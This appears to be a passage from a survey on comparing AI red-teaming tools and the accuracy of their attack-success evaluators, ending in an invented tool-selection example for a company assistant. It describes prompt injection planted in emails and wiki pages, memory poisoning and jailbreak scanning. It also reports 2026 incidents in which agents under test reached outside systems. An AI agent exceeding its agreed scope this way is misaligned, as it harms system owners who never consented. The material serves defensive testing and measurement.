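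A more basic limit of these comparisons is that they may not reveal a lack of recovery controls. Only Truong-Le and colleagues could notice how few there are, because they sorted safeguards by function. In a matrix whose rows are threats, a scanner that finds poisoned memory and a program that repairs it would both get a mark for memory poisoning. The company could fill every row and still be unable to restore its assistant after an attack. A list of capabilities avoids this problem if it has separate rows for finding, blocking, limiting and repairing.

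### Agents that reached outside systems during tests

Between July and September 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which agents undergoing security evaluations reached systems outside the test environment. These incidents are a useful check on the taxonomies because they show a danger that testing can create.

The threat taxonomies do include something close to it. Shen and colleagues have a row for sandbox escape, in which commands written by a model break out of their restricted environment and reach the host computer. Baek and colleagues list it too. Both descriptions fit an agent that gets through a barrier better than one that uses a network connection the testers left open by mistake, because the second agent has not had to escape from anything.

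The usual assumptions about attackers also don't fit security evaluations. King and colleagues consider three attackers: someone who tampers with a tool, someone who plants hostile content, and a user who asks for something harmful. In an evaluation, the testers may legitimately tell an agent to attack, and the harm comes when it attacks a system that nobody agreed to include.

The product matrix could mislead a buyer about sandbox escape. AI-Infra-Guard is the only one of the five products marked for it, but it is a scanner that analyses attack patterns before a system is deployed. A company could count the row as covered and still have nothing that confines an agent during a test.

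Containment of the test environment is harder to find among the listed capabilities. None of the tasks Dror describes for OWASP's nine stages involves keeping tests from reaching other systems, although OWASP's own wording may include such a task. Yee's catalogue does not record such controls either. Truong-Le and colleagues count 48 containment safeguards, but they define containment as limiting the damage from a successful attack on an agent. Many of the same techniques, such as sandboxes and restricted networks, would also work for tests, but a team has to think of using them for that purpose.

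King and colleagues put containment outside the scope of their research, but they carefully contained their own attacks when recording them. They replaced real credentials with invented ones and intercepted all outbound traffic from the test machine. Their attacks sent stolen data only to internet addresses reserved for documentation, which lead to no real computer. An automatic check rejected any attack code that mentioned a real credential file or an outside address. The researchers also ran every session in a separate container, but they treated this only as a backup because capable agents can sometimes break out.

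The methods exist, but the tool taxonomies seem to lack a row for them. That row might describe the capability as "keep an agent under test from reaching any system outside the agreed scope, and stop the test if it tries". It would belong under both Test & Evaluate and Operate, since red teams also attack running systems. Both teams would share it, with the red team setting the scope and the blue team enforcing it.

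The company could use this row immediately. If testers ask the assistant to misuse its tools, some of the attack traffic could reach the outside currency server, whose owner never agreed to take part. The test copy of the assistant therefore needs a stand-in for that server and a mailbox that delivers nothing. Adding the row to a taxonomy would at least lead a buyer to ask each seller how its harness confines the agents it tests, though the row alone would not have prevented the 2026 incidents.

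### Gaps made by cutting categories finely

A sceptic could argue that most of these gaps are artificial, because they depend on how finely a taxonomy divides threats. Someone who wants to show more gaps in the market can split threats into narrower categories, and a seller can merge them to look more thorough.

The five MCP products show that the sceptic has a point. Shen and colleagues match each of their 38 threats to entries on OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications and on its list for agentic applications. If an OWASP entry counts as covered whenever one of its matching threats has a mark, the same products score as follows:

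| Taxonomy | Categories with a mark | Joint coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-38 | 10 of 38 | 26% |
| OWASP LLM applications, 2025 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| OWASP agentic applications | 6 of 10 | 60% |

The products' joint coverage has risen from 26% to 60% without any change to the products themselves. Both figures are accurate, so a seller could quote the higher one and a competitor the lower.

Written rules for dividing categories do not fully solve the problem. Truong-Le and colleagues had two people independently list the safeguards in the same sources. One recorded 412 and the other 218, with only 172 in common. The researchers settled the differences by returning to the sources and applying fixed rules, and ended with 452, though another team could quite possibly have ended with 300.

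Some gaps remain however the threats are grouped. No tool is marked as covering prompt injection in MCP-38, and that is still true after the 38 threats are merged into OWASP's ten categories. On the agentic list, goal hijack and human-agent trust exploitation also remain without a tool. Merging categories can hide a gap only if another threat in the same group has a tool, and none of the threats in these groups has one. A buyer can find such gaps by recalculating coverage with a shorter list and seeing which categories still have no tool.

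Fine divisions are also justified when tools differ along the same lines. Shen and colleagues separate direct from indirect prompt injection because the two require different detection methods. The company's chat-window tester can attempt only one of them, so a single row for both would hide that limitation.

Other divisions add little. The detailed list from Nguyen and colleagues has separate entries for exhausting a system's image models, its audio transcription and its planning software. All three attacks waste computing resources, and a firm spending limit for each session might stop them all. A coverage table with a row for each attack would then show three gaps when only one control is missing.

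A rule for grouping threats may not work for grouping tools. Truong-Le and colleagues treat hostile instructions in web pages, emails, documents and tool replies as a single attack if they exploit the same confusion between instructions and data. That is sensible for explaining why the attack works, but a tester may have a tool that can send poisoned emails and cannot write to the document store. A tool taxonomy should therefore keep two tasks in separate rows if a product could do one but not the other. By that rule, the company should have separate rows for planting instructions in emails and in its wiki.

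## Comparing tools that claim the same capability

Two tools can both be marked as able to plant instructions in emails and still differ greatly. One may write better attacks, while the other may be better at recognising which attacks worked. The attack success rate depends on both abilities, so a buyer cannot tell from two sellers' rates which ability explains the difference.

### Four scanners on four models

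Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research present their 2024 paper, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, as the first hands-on comparison of such tools that they know of. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval (Meta's tool for finding security problems in generated code) against four models, using about 5,000 prompts in all. The tools offered some 35 partly overlapping types of attack, which they grouped into five categories. Jailbreaking was the only category that all four tools covered. The table shows the success rates that each tool's own evaluator reported.

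| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command-R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

All four tools would get the same mark for jailbreak testing in a coverage matrix, but their results differ widely. The attack success rate against GPT-4o was 55% with garak and 8% with Giskard. GPT-4o also looks weaker than Llama 3 in garak's results but slightly stronger in Giskard's.

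To check the evaluators, the researchers labelled 1,045 responses by hand. They identified the goal of each attack, decided whether the response met it, and compared their labels with the tools' results. Every tool made notable errors. The largest margin of error was 26%, for garak's attacks meant to elicit biased text from Command-R, where the reported success rate was only 23%. Brokman and colleagues say this margin corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. They left out ambiguous responses, which are probably the hardest to judge, so the evaluators may do worse in ordinary use.

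The mistakes had various causes:

- A word-matching rule in Giskard treated "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had written that it was willing to produce unethical content.
- A garak detector looked for a name followed by a colon and missed a successful attack because the model left out the colon.
- PyRIT's evaluating model read a response with one refusal and one harmful answer, noticed the harmful answer, and still counted the attack as a failure because the response contained a refusal.
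- A model in Giskard made up a requirement that responses include a way to report problems. The evaluator then marked a proper refusal to explain hacking as a security failure.

Brokman and colleagues conclude that garak has the most effective attacks and PyRIT the most reliable evaluators, but neither conclusion is secure. Garak's high success rates come from its own evaluators, which made some of the largest errors. PyRIT's lead depends on a few error margins that look too small to be right. For example, the results include a margin of 0.12% for a group of garak attacks with only 60 labelled prompts, where a single mistake would be 1.7%. These figures may be fractions printed as percentages, so that 0.12% means 12%. As printed, PyRIT's margins average about 8.1% and Giskard's 8.8%. If the suspicious figures are fractions, the averages become about 12.3% and 11.2%, which puts Giskard ahead.

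The versions tested date from the second half of 2024, so a buyer should not use these figures to choose between today's tools. The researchers' proposed quality standard is still useful. They suggest that a scanner should count as detecting a type of vulnerability only if its evaluator reaches a set accuracy for that type. Under that rule, a tool would need both suitable attacks and a sufficiently accurate evaluator to earn a mark in a coverage matrix.

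### Two evaluators and the same responses

The four tools sent different prompts, so their results could not show how much of the difference came from the evaluators. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacks and responses fixed and changed only the evaluator. It also comes from Fujitsu and shares two authors with the earlier study, so it is not an independent confirmation.

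The researchers ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and GPT-5-mini. They ran each scan three times, with up to 100 prompts per category, and collected about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

Garak's own evaluators then judged every response, and so did Grok-4.1, a language model with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. About 82% of garak's evaluators follow fixed rules, such as searching for a phrase. For each category, the researchers calculated a disagreement rate:

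*D* = responses on which the two evaluators disagree ÷ all responses

The two reported success rates cannot differ by more than *D*, but they can differ by less. Suppose two evaluators each flag 30 of the same 200 responses, but only 20 responses are on both lists. Each evaluator flagged 10 that the other did not, so they disagree on 20 responses and *D* is 10%, yet both report a success rate of 15%. A company that looked only at the rates would not notice that the evaluators disagreed about which attacks succeeded.

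Erez and colleagues called a category unstable if *D* was above 5%, and 22 of the 25 categories were. In six, the evaluators disagreed on more than half of the responses. The lowest rate was 1.3%, for an attack that asks a model to continue a text, and the highest was 97%, for one that tests whether the model goes along with misleading claims. Two evaluators that guessed at random would disagree about half the time, so a rate of 97% suggests that they used nearly opposite definitions of success.

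Disagreement alone does not show which evaluator is right. The researchers therefore had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the responses in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts, and used its answers as the reference. Garak's evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. The averages hide large differences between categories:

| Attack category | Garak's evaluator | Grok-4.1 |
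|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Requests for malware | 21% | 95% |
| Direct prompt injection | 80% | 91% |
| Instructions hidden in a longer text | 89% | 91% |
| Reproducing training text | 88% | 79% |

Garak's own evaluators did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, including the last one in the table, so accuracy peaked at 89.9% when Grok-4.1 replaced them in 17 categories and fell to 89.3% when it replaced them in all 22. The first few replacements raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents per scan, whereas replacing them all cost an extra $5.25. Nearly half of Grok-4.1's input came from attacks that hide instructions in a longer text, where it improved accuracy by only two percentage points.

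These accuracy figures measure agreement with another language model, and two models can make the same mistake. As a check, the first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted a failed attack as a success. One person's labels are a weak reference, but they are unlikely to contain enough errors to explain an evaluator's 2% accuracy.

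Erez and colleagues also report that a success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, which they calculate by adding and subtracting the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The true difference would be that large only if every error went the same way, so the range is best read as an outer limit.

### When two success rates can be compared

Some comparisons would still be meaningless even with better evaluators. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical researcher would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however accurate the records were. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response is a similar mistake.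 The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures what the tester claims it does.

To check for coherence, a tester has to specify what counts as success, the attacker's goals, and what the attacker may know and do. For the company assistant, success might mean an unauthorised refund in the payment records. The goals might cover refunds of various sizes, and the attacker might be able to send one email but not edit the wiki. A success rate measured for an attacker who can send 50 emails would not apply to this attacker.

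The number of tries can matter as much as the quality of the attack. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries for each request, and the best succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded at least once for 83% of them. The studies used different evaluators, so the comparison is not exact, but a buyer should ask how a tool compares with simply repeating the original request.

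The prompts can also undermine validity. Some of the supposedly harmful requests in Junjie Chu and colleagues' study were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate it in one case, might in seven, and clearly would not in two. A high success rate on innocuous prompts mostly shows that the model answers ordinary questions.

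Changing the evaluator can even reverse a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used a jailbreak on two of Anthropic's models:

| Evaluator | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks weaker than Claude Haiku under the fixed rules but stronger under ChatGPT's verdicts. This reversal came from the measurement. These models are old, and the results aren't evidence about Anthropic's current ones. The rates also can't show which evaluator was right, since that would require a set of responses with trustworthy labels.

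Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting an evaluator's accuracy separately for each target and attack method. A seller's overall figure, such as "our evaluator is 92% accurate", is therefore not enough for a buyer. That figure may come from tests on chatbots that refuse in plain words, and the evaluator may do much worse on an assistant that says it cannot help with a refund but issues it anyway.

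Their argument applies to success rates, but not all red teaming needs to measure a rate. If a tester gets the assistant to pay even one false refund, the company has a problem to fix, however rarely the attack works.

### Working out the effect of evaluator errors

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the formula for evaluator errors uses sensitivity (the share of successful attacks that the evaluator recognises, or TPR) and specificity (the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures, or 1 − FPR):

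observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose testers send the company assistant 200 poisoned emails and 20 of them work, a true success rate of 10%. The table shows what two hypothetical evaluators would report on average.

| | 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 70% sensitivity, 85% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks recognised | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
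| Failed attacks wrongly flagged | 9 of 180 | 27 of 180 |
| Total reported | 27 | 41 |
| Observed rate | 13.5% | 20.5% |

The 70/85 evaluator recognises fewer of the real successes but reports a higher success rate, because about two-thirds of the successes it reports are false alarms. Someone would have to investigate these. A buyer who assumed that the tool reporting more weaknesses was better would choose the wrong one.

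The 70/85 evaluator would also understate progress. If the company repaired the assistant and halved the true rate to 5%, the measured rate would fall only from 20.5% to 17.75%. If no attack worked, the measured rate would still be 15%.

A tester who knows an evaluator's sensitivity and specificity can undo the bias:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

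For the 70/85 evaluator, this gives (0.205 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.055 ÷ 0.55, or 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled responses and reporting the uncertainty in the result. That uncertainty can be large when attacks rarely succeed. If the company labelled 50 randomly chosen responses, only about five would be successes, and each one would shift the estimated sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

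The formula assumes one try per attack. When a tool makes several tries and stops at the first apparent success, the chance of a false positive grows with each try. An evaluator that wrongly flags 5% of failures as successes would report at least one success in 20 failed tries about 64% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Best-of-N, an attack that makes many tries, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false positives. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

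Some responses never get a proper verdict, for example because the evaluator cannot process them. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Security* against recording these as failed attacks, which they argue hides the most evasive and severe responses. Suppose an evaluator marks 30 of 200 attacks as successes and 150 as failures, and cannot judge the other 20. Counting those 20 as failures gives a success rate of 15%, but the rate would be 25% if all of them had worked. A tool that reported the 20 separately would let the company check them.

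Noumi and colleagues suggest having a second evaluator check the attacks that the first one flags. In the illustration, if the 90/95 evaluator checked the 41 reports from the 70/85 evaluator, it would confirm about 13 of the 14 real successes and wrongly confirm only one or two of the 27 false alarms. It could not recover the six successes that the 70/85 evaluator missed. The calculation assumes that the two evaluators make unrelated errors. Noumi and colleagues point out that the benefit disappears when the errors are correlated. Correlation seems likely if both evaluators are language models, because they might misread the same polite refusal.

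### A flag in the wrong place

Buyers of defence tools face similar problems. *SkillSecurer* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) compares scanners for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. An attacker can hide malicious instructions in a skill. Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent offer scanners that look for them, but the paper lists no published accuracy results for any of the three. It cites a benchmark in which rule-based scanners found 21–35% of attacks for most types of prompt injection and agent hijacking, while scanners built on language models found up to 98%.

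Mecca and colleagues also point out that a scanner may flag a skill because of a harmless line and miss the malicious one, and most benchmarks will still count this as a detection. In one study they cite, a scanner's top-ranked passage was the right one in only 19% of cases. They therefore recorded exactly what they had inserted into each skill and checked whether the scanner found it. By this measure, their own scanner was the only one they tested that detected all 345 test attacks. They designed both the test and the winning scanner, so a buyer should wait for someone else to repeat the result.

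The company could use the same method on its input filter. If it planted an instruction in a wiki page and the filter blocked the page, someone should check which sentence caused the block. A filter that blocked the page only because it contained the word "refund" would also block the company's real refund policy.

### OWASP's criteria for vendors

Many buyers cannot tell whether an AI red-teaming vendor can test a real system or only runs a packaged set of jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026). OWASP released its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* in early February 2026 to help buyers tell the difference. The guide covers both consultants and automated tools.

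The guide divides the tested systems into simple and advanced. Simple systems include chatbots and assistants that search company documents. Vendors should be able to test them with long conversations, false personas, attacks on document retrieval and repeated attempts. Advanced systems call tools, use MCP or consist of several agents. Testing them also requires attacks on tool calls, persistent memory and permissions, such as getting an ordinary user's agent to invoke an administrator's tool.

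The company assistant might look simple because it searches documents, but it can also pay refunds, which makes it advanced. usd's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) criticises the division between simple and advanced systems as too broad, because even a chatbot that seems simple may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. usd also argues that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence and neglects the web pages, apps and servers around an AI system. usd sells penetration tests by human experts, so it has a commercial interest in the second objection. The first objection is sound, and a buyer can avoid the problem by listing what the system can do before deciding which questions to ask.

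According to Help Net Security's summary of the guide, good signs include reproducible multi-turn tests, custom attacks that find something new, and reports that explain the effect on the business. People should also verify the most serious findings. Bad signs include a stock jailbreak library presented as original work, promises of complete coverage or one-click testing, and tests that examine only the model's text.

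OWASP wants vendors to use metrics that match the system. For a simple system, these include how often attacks jailbreak the model or get past its guardrails. For an advanced system, they include the rate of unsafe tool calls and how often one agent contaminates another. A vendor that offers only a security score out of 100 should explain how it calculates severity and how a customer could reproduce the result.

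The criteria address several of the measurement problems, though a buyer needs to ask some further questions.

| Problem | What OWASP's criteria ask for | What the buyer should also ask |
|---|---|---|
| Rates that allow different numbers of tries | Tests with repeated attempts | How many tries does each rate allow? |
| False alarms | Human checks of serious findings | How many of the other findings are false? |
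| Successful attacks that the evaluator misses | Nothing specific in Help Net Security's account | What is the evaluator's sensitivity on systems like ours? |
| Scores with unclear definitions | Transparent metrics | Do two vendors define success in the same way? |
| Results that vary between runs | Reproducible tests and logs that allow an exact replay | How much does the rate change when we repeat the test? |

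The largest omission is missed attacks, which are successful attacks that the evaluator recorded as failures. Checking serious findings can remove false alarms, but nobody checks the recorded failures. Someone has to read a sample of those as well to find the missed attacks.

The guide also recommends that vendors provide a sandbox for destructive tool calls and support automatic retesting when developers change the software. The sandbox partly supplies the containment capability that the tool taxonomies seem to lack. The guide advises buyers to ask how long the vendor keeps their data, who can see it, and whether it passes to an outside model provider. This last question is easy to overlook when a tool uses a language model as its evaluator, but every response from the assistant, including any customer record it leaks, may go to that model's provider.

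### Choosing between two tools for the company assistant

Suppose the company wants a red-team tool that does more than its chat-window tester and has found two candidates, Tool A and Tool B. Both tools and all the results below are invented.

The company works out which capabilities it needs from the threats. OWASP AI Exchange lists six that go beyond single-turn tests: goal hijacking, unauthorised tool calls, spread between agents, memory poisoning, escape by the agent, and abuse of delegation between agents. The company has only one agent, so it crosses out spread and delegation and records the reason. It turns the remaining four threats into eight capabilities and decides that five are essential.

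| Capability | Essential? | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant an instruction in the wiki and load it through the real search | Yes | Claimed, not shown | Shown |
| Plant an instruction in an email | Yes | Shown | Shown |
| Alter a reply from an outside tool | No | Shown | Not claimed |
| Plant a false note in memory and test it in a later conversation | No | Shown | Not claimed |
| Attack over several messages | No | Shown | Shown |
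| Check refunds and outgoing mail to see whether an attack worked | Yes | Not claimed | Shown |
| Store an attack and replay it | Yes | Shown | Shown |
| Keep the test inside the agreed scope | Yes | Shown | Shown |

**Coverage.** Tool A's data sheet claims seven of the eight capabilities, and Tool B's claims six. The company asks each seller for a demonstration. Tool A's shows that it pastes the text of a wiki page into the chat, which does not test the search, so the company stops counting that capability. Each tool now covers six of the eight, though together they would cover all of them. Only Tool B has every essential capability. But the company could write its own check of the refund records, and Tool A can test the memory file, so the company keeps considering both tools.

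To compare the two tools fairly, the company sets up an isolated test copy of its assistant with invented customers. It gives both tools the same ten goals, such as obtaining a refund or leaking an address. Each tool writes 20 emails for each goal and sends each email once. The company restores the copy after every attempt so that a note left in memory cannot help the next attack. It then checks the tools' reported results against the refund records and outgoing mail.

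| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 200 | 200 |
| Successes reported by the tool | 41 (20.5%) | 29 (14.5%) |
| Successes in the company's records | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) |
| Real successes recognised | 14 | 27 |
| Real successes missed | 6 | 3 |
| False alarms | 27 | 2 |

Tool A reports a higher success rate than Tool B, but Tool B's attacks worked more often. Tool A's evaluator checks only the assistant's replies, so it counts a promised refund as a success even when the assistant never issued it. Tool B missed three refunds because they went through after it had stopped checking.

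The company should not conclude that Tool B writes better attacks. With 200 emails each, the 95% interval for the difference in true rates runs from about 1.5 percentage points in Tool A's favour to 11.5 in Tool B's. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because 20 emails with the same goal are likely to resemble each other. The difference in false alarms, 27 against 2, is far too large to be due to chance.

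The company then runs two more checks. First, it disconnects the refund tool and repeats the refund attacks. No refund is possible now, so any refund that a product reports must be a false alarm, and nobody has to label the responses. Second, it reconnects the refund tool and replays ten successful attacks from each product, five times each. An attack that works in four of five replays gives the company a baseline for judging a later repair. If the company had seen the attack work only once, it could easily mistake a chance failure for a successful repair.

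**Data handling.** Tool A sends the assistant's replies to an outside model provider for scoring. This is harmless in a trial with invented customers, but it could expose real customers' data if the company later tested the live system. Tool B can check the records on the company's own machines.

The company chooses Tool B, records memory and replies from outside tools as coverage gaps, and asks a programmer to build tests for both in Inspect. It keeps the 400 responses from the trial, along with the matching refund and mail records. When Tool B's seller releases a new evaluator, the company can run it on the saved material before comparing new success rates with old ones.
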